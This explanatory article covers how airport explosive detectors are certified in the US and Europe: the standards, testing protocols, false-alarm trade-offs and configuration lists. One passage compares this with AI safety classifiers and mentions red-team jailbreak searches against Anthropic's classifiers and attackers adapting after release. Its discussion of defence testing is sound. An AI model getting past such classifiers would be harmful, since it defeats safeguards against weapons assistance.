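# Certifying airport threat detectors against attackers who adapt, and what it teaches about testing AI safety classifiers

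## What does it mean to certify an automated threat detector?

An automated threat detector is a machine that flags bags or passengers that may be carrying an explosive, a weapon or another threat, before any person has looked at them. Governments certify these machines before airports use them. Certification is a pass/fail finding that a machine meets a detection standard. *Aviation Security* (2019), from the US Government Accountability Office, defines a detection standard as the prohibited items a machine must detect, the minimum rate at which it must detect them, and the maximum false alarm rate. Undercover testers have still carried mock weapons and bombs past certified machines and the staff beside them, so it matters what certification guarantees. Developers of AI systems face a similar question about the filters they put around their models.

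### Lockerbie and the 1990 Act

On 21 December 1988, a suitcase bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 259 people on the aircraft and 11 on the ground. The victims' families pressed for an inquiry. Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey, who had called for the inquiry and later served on it, said in *Findings and Recommendations of the Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism* (1990) that the US administration resisted at first. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) held its hearings from November 1989 and reported in May 1990.

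Much of the commission's criticism concerned one detector, backed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated aviation security. The machine used thermal neutron analysis, a nuclear technique that detects the nitrogen in many explosives. The FAA intended to make US airlines install 150 of them, at an estimated cost of $175 million. The commission found that FAA staff had used their own best guess to set the quantity of explosive the machine must detect, without any study of how much it takes to destroy an aircraft. No independent body had tested the machine under a scientific protocol. The commission also judged that it could not detect a bomb the size of the one that brought down Flight 103 without an unacceptable number of false alarms.

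The head of the FAA replied that no better device existed and that passenger safety required using the best one available. The commission thought that widespread deployment would give travellers "a false sense of protection" and discourage companies from developing anything better.

The U.S. Congress largely agreed with the commission in the *Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990*. From November 1990, nobody could require airlines to buy or deploy explosive detection equipment unless the FAA Administrator had certified it. Certification required tests showing that the equipment could detect, "under realistic air carrier operating conditions", the amounts, configurations and types of explosive that an attacker would likely use to cause catastrophic damage to an airliner. The FAA had to develop the test protocols with outside scientists.

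Under the Act, a machine needed certification only if the FAA was going to require its use. The FAA could still buy and deploy uncertified machines itself. As an exception, it could also require uncertified machines for up to 18 months if the Administrator determined that they would significantly enhance security. The central rule remains in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, although a different agency now issues the certificate.

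Congress also allowed 18 months for the tests, but the FAA took much longer to certify anything. In *Statement for the Record*, Hallowell (2008), who directed the government laboratory that runs the tests, says the standard was published in 1992. A government status list, *Recommendations of the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism*, puts it in September 1993. Both give 1994 as the year the first machine passed. It was the CTX 5000, a CT scanner made by InVision. The neutron machines that the FAA had wanted to make compulsory could not meet the new standard.

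### What the machines measure

US practice reserves the name explosives detection system (EDS) for a machine that alarms on explosives in bags "without intervention by a human operator", as a 1998 National Research Council report put it. Most are computed tomography (CT) scanners, similar to those in hospitals. The scanner passes X-rays through the bag and reconstructs a three-dimensional image. Software then estimates properties of the objects inside, such as mass and density, and compares them with the government's criteria for explosives. A National Academies committee pointed out in 2013 that, strictly speaking, CT cannot detect explosives, only objects whose measured properties fall within the criteria. S&TR's *Preventing Terror in the Skies* (2011), an article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, attributes false alarms to harmless materials that share those properties.

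Staff examine a checked bag only after the screening software raises an alarm. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* describes the steps that follow, which are called alarm resolution. An officer first looks at the image and may clear the bag. If the officer does not clear it, the bag goes to an inspection room, where staff examine the suspicious item or test it for traces of explosive. Anything they cannot clear goes to a bomb disposal team. Alarm resolution can correct a false alarm but not a miss, because a bag that the software clears goes to the aircraft without reaching the staff.

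A trace detector looks for the tiny particles or vapour that an explosive leaves behind. Typically an officer wipes a bag or a passenger's hands with a swab and puts the swab into the instrument. Many instruments use ion mobility spectrometry, which gives the molecules an electric charge and tells them apart by how fast they drift through a gas. The result gives information about chemistry but not shape. An alarm shows contact with a substance, which doesn't establish that there is a bomb. Human judgement is needed before the machine is used as well as after, since somebody has to choose what to swab and do it properly. According to Hallowell, some of the laboratory's standard particle samples therefore test the screener and the detector together, as a single system.

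A body scanner, which US documents call advanced imaging technology, images a passenger and automatically marks anomalies. The common type uses millimetre waves, which pass through clothing and reflect off the body and any objects on it. In 1999, every such imager still needed a person to interpret a revealing picture of the passenger. The National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection*, published that year, predicted that objections over privacy and health would keep the technology out of airports. Software now reads the image first and shows an officer where on the body to look, and the officer finds out what is there, usually with a pat-down. The scanner cannot tell whether an anomaly is dangerous, and its errors affect some passengers more than others. The GAO reported in 2023 that the scans can send people who wear religious headwear, for example, for extra screening more often than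 other passengers.

### Detection, false alarms and throughput

Three numbers describe how well a detector performs. The probability of detection is the share of real threats that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share that don't. The probability of false alarm is the share of harmless items that trigger an alarm. Throughput is the number of bags or passengers the detector handles per hour.

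A standard needs to cover detection, false alarms and speed together. A machine that alarmed on every bag would have a perfect probability of detection but be useless. The FAA's test for an EDS, as the National Academies described it, therefore set a minimum detection rate, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum speed of 450 bags an hour. The detection and false-alarm limits are classified. *ALERT AATR Final Report* (Paglieroni, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2018) describes a more detailed specification, which may set separate detection and false-alarm goals for each material.

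People in the field often use "false alarm rate" and "probability of false alarm" interchangeably, but the 2013 National Academies committee distinguished them. It used the probability to describe an individual bag, where it depends on the contents, the scanner and the software. It used the rate to mean the number of false alarms divided by all the bags scanned, including bags on which the machine could reach no decision. Because the rate also depends on what passengers pack, it can differ between two airports that run identical machines.

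Why not simply demand more detection and fewer false alarms? Suppose a detector gives each bag a score for how closely its contents resemble an explosive, and alarms whenever the score reaches some threshold. Suppose too that harmless bags score 40 on average and bags with a real threat score 65, and that both groups spread around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. (These figures are invented for the example.) The threshold then fixes both probabilities at once:

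| Threshold | Probability of detection | Probability of false alarm | False alarms per 10,000 harmless bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 69% | 2.3% | 228 |
| 50 | 93% | 16% | 1,587 |
| 45 | 98% | 31% | 3,085 |

About 24% of the threats and 14% of the harmless bags score between 50 and 60, so a threshold low enough to catch those threats also flags those harmless bags. The trade-off gets worse as the threshold drops further. Lowering it from 50 to 45 gains less than five percentage points of detection and nearly doubles the false alarms.

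Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, engineers have to separate the scores of threats and harmless bags more clearly, with a better sensor or better software. If an improved machine gave threats an average score of 80 and left everything else unchanged, a threshold of 60 would catch 98% of them with only 2.3% false alarms. More time per bag can help in the same way. The 2013 committee thought that estimates of mass and density would be near-perfect with unlimited time, but bags have to be screened before their flights leave.

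The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism had found this trade-off in the neutron machine. Operators could apparently adjust the machine to detect smaller quantities of explosive, but false alarms then rose far above what the FAA's specification allowed. They could also reduce false alarms by running bags through a second time, but the machine then missed more threats. The commission calculated that if the machine alarms on 80% of real threats in each pass and a bag must trigger it twice, it catches only 64% of threats (0.8 × 0.8). This calculation assumes the two passes are independent. If the machine tends to give the same result for the same bag, the second pass loses fewer threats but also removes fewer false alarms.

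Where to set the threshold depends partly on money. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which replaced the FAA's regime for US airport screening, told the 2013 committee that each percentage point of false alarms cost the government millions of dollars a year, mainly in staff time. The TSA had given detection a high priority and accepted the false alarms.

### Nature and the attacker

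Most certification in aviation guards against accidents. An engineer who tests an engine against hail or birds can assume that neither will change much after the engine passes. If the test conditions were a fair sample of the real ones, the result should hold in service.

Airport screening faces adaptive attackers, who learn how a defence works and choose their attacks accordingly. The mix of threats a detector meets therefore depends partly on the detector itself, because attackers are less likely to choose threats it catches well. A probability of detection measured on a fixed set of test items is still accurate for those items, but it may not hold for the next attack, and repeating the same test can't show whether it will.

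The wording of the 1990 Act contains this difficulty. The equipment must detect the explosives that "would be likely to be used", which is a forecast of what an opponent will choose. Congress seems to have recognised that the forecast would become outdated, since another section of the Act gave the FAA 180 days to review the threats to civil aviation, including technologies that attackers might use in future. The FAA approved the review in May 1991 and had updated it twice by about 1996. Lautenberg gave a recent example of the problem when he complained that the security programme was still aimed largely at hijackers, although terrorists had already come to prefer bombs. Keeping the standard secret is another way to slow an attacker's learning, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how demanding the test is.

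An AI safety classifier has the same form. It is a model that reads the inputs or outputs of an AI system and blocks or flags harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier's threshold sets the same trade-off as a detector's. In one experiment the researchers tuned it to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, much as a standard caps false alarms. The computing it requires is a practical constraint, as throughput is at an airport. To test the system, a red team (people assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses) spent more than 1,700 hours looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI system to give help its safeguards should refuse. After release, attackers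 can try methods the red team did not, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that adversaries typically develop new attacks on defences that used to work. Anthropic set the target, organised the testing and judged the result, whereas the 1990 Act gave a government agency responsibility for certifying airport detectors and brought outside scientists into the design of the test.

### Who certifies and who checks

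The FAA certified detectors in the United States until 2001. The *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001), passed after the attacks of 11 September, created the TSA and gave it until the end of 2002 to have explosives detection systems scan all checked baggage. The TSA, which soon moved from the Department of Transportation to the new Department of Homeland Security, sets the requirements and decides which machines to deploy.

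The Transportation Security Laboratory in Atlantic City, New Jersey, does the testing. It began as an FAA laboratory and has belonged to Homeland Security's science directorate since 2006. Hallowell told Congress that passing the tests shows a machine can detect what the standard lists, but not necessarily that it will hold up in daily operation, which is for the TSA to judge.

Two watchdogs outside the TSA examine the results. The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security investigates the department's own agencies and sends undercover testers through airport checkpoints. The GAO audits federal programmes for Congress. In Europe, the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental organisation, coordinates shared testing of security equipment so that each country does not have to test every machine itself.

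## How does the United States test a detector before it reaches airports?

Before the Transportation Security Laboratory can test a machine, the TSA has to decide what the machine must detect. In 2016 the agency drew up a ranked list of more than 300 military and homemade explosives that it thought attackers were most likely to use against US aviation. It writes a separate detection standard for each type of detector.

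### From an intelligence report to a standard

The GAO described in 2019 how the TSA and Homeland Security's science directorate turn an intelligence report about a terrorist group's new homemade explosive into a standard. They first characterise the material, which means establishing its chemical and physical properties and its threat mass, the smallest amount that would threaten an aircraft. Scientists can estimate some properties by computer. For some materials, they also detonate samples and compare the blast with that of known explosives to calculate the threat mass.

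A homemade explosive has no fixed recipe, so the TSA uses the directorate's data to choose a few formulations to represent all the mixtures an attacker might make. The directorate concentrates on mixtures that would detonate and that an adversary would probably have the skill to produce. This requires judging people as well as chemistry, and an attacker with unexpected skills could prove the judgement wrong.

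The directorate then prepares samples and scans them with a high-resolution laboratory CT scanner and an explosives detection system. The Transportation Security Laboratory verifies the data and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analyses them. The result is a "region of responsibility", the range of densities and effective atomic numbers that the material can have. The effective atomic number is an average over the elements in a compound or mixture. On a graph of density against effective atomic number, each sample would be a point, and the region would be an area drawn around the points. Developers use the region to write software that recognises objects whose properties fall inside it.

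Livermore proposes the region, but the TSA decides its final boundary. As with an alarm threshold, there is a tradeoff, because a wider region covers more variants of the explosive but is also likely to include more of the harmless things people pack.

Next, the TSA checks whether machines already at airports can detect the material. If they can, the TSA doesn't pay manufacturers to develop anything new. Either way, it drafts a standard, which generally gives a minimum mass, a density range, and the detection and false alarm limits. Senior managers review and approve the draft. Officials told the GAO that they write standards without regard to what current machines can do, partly so that manufacturers know what to aim for. An approved standard may therefore describe a capability that no airport has.

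The GAO examined seven assessments of threat materials from the fiscal years 2014 to 2018 and found that the scientists had followed the same steps each time, but in five of them officials had not consistently documented key steps, such as how laboratories prepared the samples. One assessment omitted how the chemists had made the material, although it included a note that the method could affect the material's composition and so a machine's ability to detect it. In another case a senior official ordered new blast tests because the values in an existing standard looked more cautious than he expected. Nobody had recorded where those values came from, and the people who approved them had left the agency.

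The auditors checked whether the scientists followed the procedure, but did not judge whether the testing was sufficient. Still, the process they described is a clear improvement on the guesswork that the President's Commission criticised in 1990, because the quantities now come from experiments, although officials can't always identify which experiments.

### Three stages of testing

The TSA turns the standard into requirements for manufacturers, who develop a new machine or new software for an existing one. The product then goes through three stages of testing.

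The first stage is certification, which the GAO calls "a preliminary step". Staff at the Transportation Security Laboratory test whether the manufacturer's initial submission detects each category of explosive at the required rate. They can use live explosives under controlled conditions, so this stage measures the probability of detection most directly. It gives little information about how often the machine will break down over months of use, or how well it will handle the bags and working conditions at a particular airport.

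Qualification testing then supplements the laboratory's measurement of detection. At the TSA Systems Integration Facility in Washington, engineers examine reliability (how long the machine runs without failing), availability (how much of the time it is ready for use) and maintainability (how easily staff can keep it working). A scanner that detects every explosive on the list might still fail here because it is out of service too often. The TSA also runs field tests to establish that the machine is ready for the last stage.

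In the final stage, operational testing, the TSA installs units at selected airports. It evaluates whether the machine is effective and suitable in a realistic environment, and whether it can withstand cyberattacks. The TSA can also learn how the equipment affects queues and how officers deal with its alarms. Because almost no passengers carry explosives, testers have to introduce real or imitation threats to measure detection. The few airports selected may not represent the roughly 440 where the TSA oversees security.

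Operational effects can outweigh a gain in detection. In 2016 the TSA installed software aimed at one threat on a limited number of body scanners. It tested how the software affected operations and then decided against deploying it more widely. The GAO could not tell from the TSA's documents how officials had weighed the security benefit against the effects on operations.

A machine that passes all three stages goes on a qualified products list, from which the TSA can buy. The agency checks individual units after production and again after installation, to confirm that manufacturing has been consistent and that the machine works as configured. A unit that passes these checks can still deteriorate later. For the standards that the GAO studied, developing, testing and deploying new technology took two to seven years.

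### The first criteria and the first certified machine

Before anyone had rigorously tested the neutron machines, the FAA bought six for airport trials and planned to make airlines install the technology over five years. In 1989 it had concluded that the machines would be worth their cost. The GAO later estimated that the plan would cost about $897 million, roughly five times the President's Commission's figure. Besides the false alarms, airlines complained about the machines' size, price and slow speed.

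After the 1990 Act, the FAA needed criteria that any manufacturer's machine could pass or fail. In October 1991 it completed a review of the explosives that attackers had used or tried to use against civil aviation. It proposed criteria in 1992 and issued them on 10 September 1993, which probably explains why official accounts give different years for the first standard. The criteria covered only a bomb's main explosive charge.

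CT had been the most promising technology for some time, but a CT system that the FAA tested in November 1992 was too slow and had a high false alarm rate. The agency paid the contractor another $979,500 to find devices that could work alongside it. In December 1993 the FAA had 40 explosives detection projects and had tested seven devices in its laboratory, none of which fully met the standard. Its scientific advisers thought certifying a machine could take another two to five years. FAA officials said publicly that they did not expect manufacturers to meet the standard, and that in January 1995 they would decide whether to adopt an interim one. InVision's CTX 5000, a CT machine, passed in 1994, before that decision was due.

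In 1998 the FAA gave machines a second way to earn a certificate, by detecting detonators, the small devices that set off a main charge. According to the FAA's *Explosives Detection Systems* (1998), the agency had collected designs from 38 detonator manufacturers in the United States and 20 other countries, and it used reports on past attacks to help decide which types to include.

The Air Line Pilots Association objected that detonators would be too hard to find in cluttered bags, that a detonator detector would let bulk explosives through, and that the change weakened the original criteria. The FAA replied that a machine would pass only if it found detonators reliably, even in cluttered bags. It also pointed out that a main-charge detector would not identify detonators, and that neither component was likely to destroy an aircraft by itself.

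The FAA's logic is sound if a bomb needs both parts and the machine reliably finds one of them. But after 1998, two machines could hold EDS certificates and detect entirely different things, so anyone relying on a certificate needed to know which test the machine had passed. When the FAA issued the amendment, it was still developing the test plan for detonator detectors.

The FAA would certify only complete systems. It might test a component, or a device that was too slow or raised too many false alarms, and attest to its performance to help the manufacturer find partners. This attestation did not approve the product for use. Manufacturers had to submit their own test results before the FAA would accept a machine, and they paid the direct costs of certification.

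### The 1993 testing protocol

The FAA based its test plan for main charges on a general protocol for testing explosives detectors. In March 1990, it had asked independent consultants to test one of the neutron machines at Kennedy Airport in New York, and it then asked them to write the protocol. A National Research Council committee revised the protocol and published it in 1993.

The National Research Council's *Testing Protocols and Performance Criteria* recommended that an organisation outside the FAA carry out all certification tests and report directly to the FAA Administrator, so that the testers would have no stake in the result. The FAA was paying to develop some of the technologies it would later have to judge, and the potential market was large. As a second choice, a group inside the agency could run the tests if it was insulated from pressure. In both cases an outside board would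 review the plans, data and findings. The FAA kept the tests at its own technical centre in Atlantic City.

The protocol separates certification, which gives a complete system a pass or a fail, from verification, which measures how a device performs:

| | Certification | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass or fail | Measurements, such as detection at different false alarm rates |
| Place | Dedicated FAA site | Dedicated FAA site or an airport |
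| Threats | Real explosives | Real explosives, or simulants at airports |
| Bags | Standard set | Standard set or passengers' bags |

A simulant is a harmless material that imitates the properties a detector measures, so its quality depends on the detector. A simulant for a neutron machine must have the right nitrogen content, for example, which may be irrelevant to an X-ray scanner. To validate a simulant, testers put the real explosive and then the simulant in the same place in the same bag, scan each at least ten times and compare the readings statistically. The committee preferred real explosives, even for checks at airports, until simulants improved. The detailed protocol is more practical and notes that most airports would not allow real explosives.

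The National Research Council proposed certifying detectors on a standard set of about 1,000 bags, selected from lost luggage and altered where necessary to represent different seasons, destinations and kinds of traveller. Using the same bags for every manufacturer makes the test fair and lets the FAA compare results. Passengers' bags are more realistic, but they vary with the airport and the time of year, so one machine may get a harder test than another.

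Manufacturers could study the standard bags and threats, or duplicates of them, before the test to set their alarm thresholds. They would not learn how often each threat would appear or where it would be in the bag. Once the test began, they could not change the settings, and people chosen by the FAA, with the skills of ordinary operators, would run the machine. Because manufacturers could tune the machine to the standard set beforehand, a good score may partly reflect familiarity with those particular bags.

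How many bags does a test need? The protocol's first method starts from the precision that the testers want. To estimate a probability of detection *P* to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, they need roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *P*(1 − *P*) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300 × *P*(1 − *P*)

scans of bags with explosives. If *P* is 90%, *n* is 387. A machine that alarmed on 90% of those bags could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 87% to 93%.

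The second method is a hypothesis test, which suits a pass/fail decision better. The testers assume that the machine detects at least 90% of threats and fail it only if the results make this implausible. In the protocol's example, they need 470 bags with explosives to tell a 90% machine from an 85% machine. That sample size and a 5% chance of wrongly failing a 90% machine imply a pass mark of about 412 alarms, or just under 88%. A machine whose true detection rate equaled the pass mark would pass about half the time, so the starting assumption favors borderline machines. Testers could reverse it and make the manufacturer demonstrate a rate above 90%, but good machines would then fail more often unless the sample was larger. These figures are only illustrations.

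To save effort, the protocol recommends scanning each bag at least six times with a threat and six times without, so the 387 results might come from only about 65 different bags. Testers usually learn less from rescanning a bag than from scanning a new one, so the real uncertainty could be greater than the formula gives.

To account for attackers who adapt, the committee wanted the FAA's standard to describe the countermeasures that terrorists would probably try once they knew in general how a machine worked. It also wanted a machine to enter the test only after an analysis had found that these countermeasures could not readily defeat it. For trials at airports, the protocol allows a red team to choose what goes in the test bags and pack them, though a team that does this for a few days has less time to learn than a patient attacker.

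The committee also thought a certificate should cover more than the unit in the laboratory, so it recommended controls on manufacturing quality and on changes to hardware and software, along with tests of machines in the field. It could not produce an equivalent protocol for vapour and particle detectors because nobody had a certified way to generate a known, very small quantity of explosive vapour. Testers therefore could not be sure how much they were presenting to the machine.

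### The dispute over airport testing

Under its 1993 plan, the FAA would not run its own tests at airports. In May 1994 the GAO objected that the FAA risked certifying machines that could not reliably detect explosives under actual airport conditions. The 1990 Act required evidence from "realistic" conditions, and the auditors doubted that a laboratory could reproduce them. At Miami International Airport they watched the FAA operate four devices in the baggage area under the terminal, where heat, humidity and dirt affected the equipment. Two of them were out of action for two days. The trial was meant to study baggage, so it provided no detection rates.

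The FAA required manufacturers to test their machines at airports and submit the data, but the GAO found this inadequate. Manufacturers would scan only passengers' ordinary bags, without explosives or simulants, so the data could not be used to measure how well the machines detected explosives. Manufacturers also did not have to test a unit that resembled the production model, and the FAA did not plan to observe the tests.

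FAA officials gave several reasons for testing in the laboratory rather than at airports. Airport operators were worried about live explosives, and airports differed so much that it was hard to choose representative ones. Airport testing would also add six months to a certification process that took about three months, including about a week for the laboratory test. The officials told the GAO that how often a machine broke down was not fundamental to certifying its ability to detect, and that only the airlines could weigh reliability against the purchase price.

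Officials in the FAA's parent department disagreed with the agency. They thought it could test with real explosives in the laboratory and simulants at airports, and that the results would justify the cost. The airlines' trade association wanted a full year of evaluation at all 19 of the largest, highest-security US airports.

The FAA eventually offered to test machines at airports "as necessary", after certifying them but before ordering their widespread use. The GAO did not think this would satisfy a sceptical industry, but the FAA held to its position. The GAO closed its recommendations on airport testing and reliability criteria as not implemented. The FAA nevertheless later demonstrated new baggage scanners at airports in Atlanta, San Francisco and Manila, and bought 54 of the systems it had tested.

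Both sides had a good point. Tests with live explosives belong in a laboratory, but a laboratory lacks the crowds and missed connections of an airport. Today's process still puts certification first, as the FAA's did, but it requires operational testing before full deployment, which meets much of the GAO's concern. A buyer therefore learns more from a detector's place on the qualified products list than from its certificate alone.

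Trace detectors were certified differently. The TSA's criteria, published in the Federal Register (2002) that July, required testing at airports as well as in the laboratory. A detector had to process more than 4,000 bags at an airport before the laboratory would accept it, and the TSA could supply up to 100 test articles for the manufacturer to measure detection there too. After the laboratory test, the TSA took the system to an airport in the same configuration and sampled at least 1,000 passenger bags. Representative operators had to be able to achieve the required results with the procedures provided. This makes sense because a trace detector depends on somebody taking a good sample.

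The trace criteria also define error more broadly. They limit "nuisance alarms", which include alarms on genuine traces of explosive when the bag contains no bomb.

### Checkpoint scanners and Level 2AB

The early criteria dealt with checked bags. At passenger checkpoints, the TSA has been introducing CT scanners for carry-on bags, which produce images that an officer can rotate. TSA (2023) described orders for small, medium and full-size models from three manufacturers. The scanners' software checks for explosives, and the officer checks the image for explosives and other prohibited items.

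The detection standard for these scanners has numbered levels, each more demanding than the one before. According to I-Connect007's *IDSS DETECT CT Scanner First to Achieve TSA APSS Level 1 Certification* (2020), the manufacturer IDSS reached Level 0 in January 2020 and later that year became the first to reach Level 1. The TSA can therefore use a scanner that meets a lower level while manufacturers work on the next one. The levels also make it less informative to call a scanner "certified" without saying which level it met.

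A single machine can earn several certificates over time. Smiths Detection's HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, for example, first passed the laboratory's test in 2018, under an older standard. It received Level 1 certification in July 2021, and the company said the new capability would reduce false alarms. ASDNews' *Smiths Detection's Advanced Carry-on Baggage CT Scanner Qualifies for TSA's CPSS QPL* (2023) reported that the TSA had put all three sizes of the machine on its qualified products list by March 2023.

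The company later developed a lighter model. The laboratory gave it a differential regression test, which checks whether a changed machine still performs as well as the certified original. Based on that test, Quinones (2025), in *Confirmation of Equivalence of Smiths Detection Inc. Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX*, wrote for the TSA that the new model was certified in its "as-tested" configuration and named the software version, so the certificate applies to that combination of hardware and software.

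Retesting takes time, especially with live explosives. According to NIST, the US government's measurement institute, the laboratory's test director said a shared technical standard for CT machines had significantly reduced the number and length of these tests. This helped the laboratory keep up with updates to the scanners that screen checked bags.

In 2026, certification extended to software that looks for prohibited items automatically. *Smiths Detection achieves TSA Level 2AB certification for checkpoint screening* (Airport Improvement, 27 August 2026) reported that Smiths Detection's software had met what the company calls the TSA's "most rigorous explosive detection standard" for checkpoints. The software uses machine learning to assess images of carry-on bags and flag those that need an officer's attention.

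Smiths Detection's announcement does not give detection or false alarm rates, or explain the letters A and B. The company describes the product as prohibited-item software but the standard as one for explosives, so it is unclear how well the software must recognise a gun or a knife. If officers eventually look only at the images the software selects, as they already do for checked baggage, they will no longer be able to catch its misses at the screen.

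A second company, SeeTrue, sells software for other manufacturers' scanners. According to the company's statement in HSToday's *SeeTrue’s AI Screening Automation Software Achieves TSA Certification*, the TSA certified its prohibited-item software for use with one scanner, the Analogic ConneCT. SeeTrue first installed the software at Indianapolis International Airport during the Indianapolis 500 motor race, and then at airports in several host cities of the 2026 football World Cup. The software and the scanner can come from different companies, but the certificate still applies to a particular pairing of the two.

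### What stays secret

The public can read the general requirements and most of the procedure. The 1998 criteria, for example, define an explosives detection system, name the laboratory and explain how to apply. The FAA printed only the minimum speed from the two central tables of requirements. It withheld the detection and false alarm limits, the types and quantities of explosive, the list of detonators, the requirements for alarm resolution and the details of the test objects.

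Manufacturers and others with a genuine need could apply for the full text if they had the right clearance. This affected who could take part in the debate. When the FAA proposed the 1998 amendment, it received one comment on the public sections, from the pilots' association, and five on the secret ones. In response to those five, the FAA added a detonator to the list and put its replies in a file that the public could not see.

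The TSA also restricts access to the list of approved software versions. Its public *Air Cargo Screening Technology List* (2021) refers readers to a restricted edition for them. Someone with only the public list can check that a model is approved, but not that a particular machine is running the approved software.

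## How does Europe certify detectors, and what happens when the software changes?

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) coordinates detector tests through its Common Evaluation Process, and each of its 44 member states then decides whether its own airports may use the machine. According to *ECAC Common Evaluation Process of Security Equipment* (Peral Pecharromán, 2014), national laboratories previously used different methods, which was complicated and costly for manufacturers, and states without a laboratory found it difficult to approve equipment. The member states adopted a common list of threats and launched the shared process in August 2009.

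### From a request to the public list

A manufacturer begins by sending a request form to ECAC's secretariat. A management group of national officials meets in about March, June and October to consider the requests and allocate each one to a test centre (ECAC, 2025). Six of the seven centres are in Europe, and the other is the Transportation Security Laboratory in the United States. The group considers each centre's workload, the manufacturer's deadlines and any emerging security priorities. It also rotates the work among the centres to keep the process impartial, because the manufacturer pays the centre for the test and might otherwise look for a lenient one. ECAC charges a separate administrative fee of €4,880 for a full test of up to three configurations.

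Every centre follows the same Common Testing Methodology, which has one document for each category of equipment. Manufacturers can read a summary of it, but ECAC and the EU classify the performance requirements as confidential. The manufacturer's staff train the testers to use the machine but are not allowed to attend the test.

The centre starts with a scoping test, a smaller version of the main test, to judge whether the machine's chance of passing justifies the expense of the main test. If the machine does badly, the manufacturer can withdraw it, modify it once and try again, or take the main test anyway to collect data for developing later software. The centre uses the main test, called the detailed statistical test, to determine whether the machine meets the standard. During this test it also makes exploratory measurements, such as how long a body scanner takes, which don't count towards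 the result but may indicate how the machine would perform at an airport.

The centre then gives the manufacturer its provisional results orally, using codes in place of threat names. This helps the manufacturer's engineers without telling them exactly which threats the machine missed. Meanwhile, the management group has at least 15 days to review the draft reports. Six members must explicitly endorse them, including at least three from countries whose test centres take part.

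If the machine passed, the secretariat sends the reports to all member states and the European Commission, and adds the configuration to a public list. If it failed, the secretariat sends the manufacturer a letter with the outcome and does not circulate the reports.

The public list therefore contains only successes. By October 2014, according to Peral Pecharromán, the centres had tested more than 180 configurations of liquid explosive detector, of which 82 were on the list. This suggests that many configurations fail, though it doesn't give a pass rate, since some results may still have been pending. Unpublished failures also make a pass harder to interpret. For example, a machine with a 20% chance of passing any one test would have a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. However, ECAC considers a manufacturer's testing history when it allocates tests, which may discourage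 repeated attempts.

ECAC tests detectors almost entirely in the laboratory, whereas the TSA also requires operational testing before full deployment. The only European exception is the test for explosive vapour detectors, which takes place partly at a cargo facility. ECAC gives its members guidance on checking other machines when airports install them and routinely afterwards.

### One test, many approvals

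ECAC states on its website that its evaluation "does not constitute an approval or certification". For years this meant that a machine could pass a shared test and still face different demands in each country. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2016) reported a survey from 2012 that asked European countries what evidence they required from companies bidding to supply equipment. Of the 27 that replied, 20 accepted or required a pass in ECAC's process. Seven required approval by a dedicated body in their own country, and these seven handled 55% of the passengers. Five listed TSA approval and one had no requirement. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.)

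EU law already required countries to recognise each other's approvals of liquid explosive detectors, but the Commission found no recorded case of this happening. Each country could still use its own test methods.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) would have created a single certificate valid throughout the EU. A manufacturer would have applied to the approval authority of any EU country, and an accredited laboratory would have tested the machine by a common method. The Commission's reasons were mainly commercial. Repeated testing delayed sales and raised costs, and the Commission estimated that a single certificate would increase European manufacturers' sales by an average of €22 million a year.

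The Commission also considered basing the system on publicly available standards, but rejected this because the existing requirements were classified. It considered having an EU agency run the system, but preferred national authorities, which it thought would have the broadest support. Manufacturers might then have favoured whichever authority was easiest to satisfy. In *Union certification system for aviation security screening equipment*, the European Economic and Social Committee welcomed the proposal but regretted that it lacked a single EU authority and made no provision for countries that wanted stricter requirements.

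The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 21 June 2019, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2017, later updated). By then there was a common understanding that the EU could better achieve the same goal by amending its existing aviation security rules.

In January 2020, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* made ECAC's process a mandatory precondition for approving security equipment in the EU. A machine that passes receives the status "EU Stamp pending" automatically, and the Commission allows airports to install and use it while it awaits final approval. The regulation gave the EU much of what it wanted from the 2016 proposal, although ECAC still describes approval as the responsibility of each state.

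### How to read an entry

The July 2026 list of explosives detection systems from ECAC (2026) runs to 30 pages, many of them filled with different versions of the same few machines. One entry is for the SeleCT, a scanner made by the US company Analogic:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 10-79611-02 | The manufacturer's number for this build of the scanner |
| Detection algorithm | 12.02.34 | The version of the software that decides whether to alarm |
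| Auxiliary hardware | Three models of tray | What the bags travel in |
| Operating concept | 16-120373 | The document on how staff should use the machine |
| Standard | 3.1 | The detection standard that the configuration met |
| Notification | 5 February 2026 | When ECAC announced the result |

The entry above it, from July 2025, has the same hardware and operating concept, but the algorithm is version 12.02.30 and the bags lie directly on the belt. An airport that used version 12.02.30 with trays would match neither entry. Its scanner might detect explosives well, but the airport could not cite either result as evidence, because ECAC's results are valid only for the configurations listed.

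Including the tray makes sense because the scanner has to examine the bag through it, and the list suggests that trays can affect the result. In May 2021, ECAC announced two results for the SureScan x1000 with identical hardware, algorithm and operating concept. The machine met standard 3.1 with one company's tray and only the less demanding standard 3 with another's. ECAC does not explain the difference, and the manufacturer might have sought only the lower standard for the second tray. Either way, a buyer who knew only that "the x1000 meets standard 3.1" could buy a configuration that ECAC had listed only at standard 3.

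Manufacturers themselves supply the configuration details on the list. The list also has a gap in older results because full tests that began before 2016 left out one of the EU's requirements. National authorities have to check that requirement themselves unless the machine met standard 3.1.

### When the manufacturer changes something

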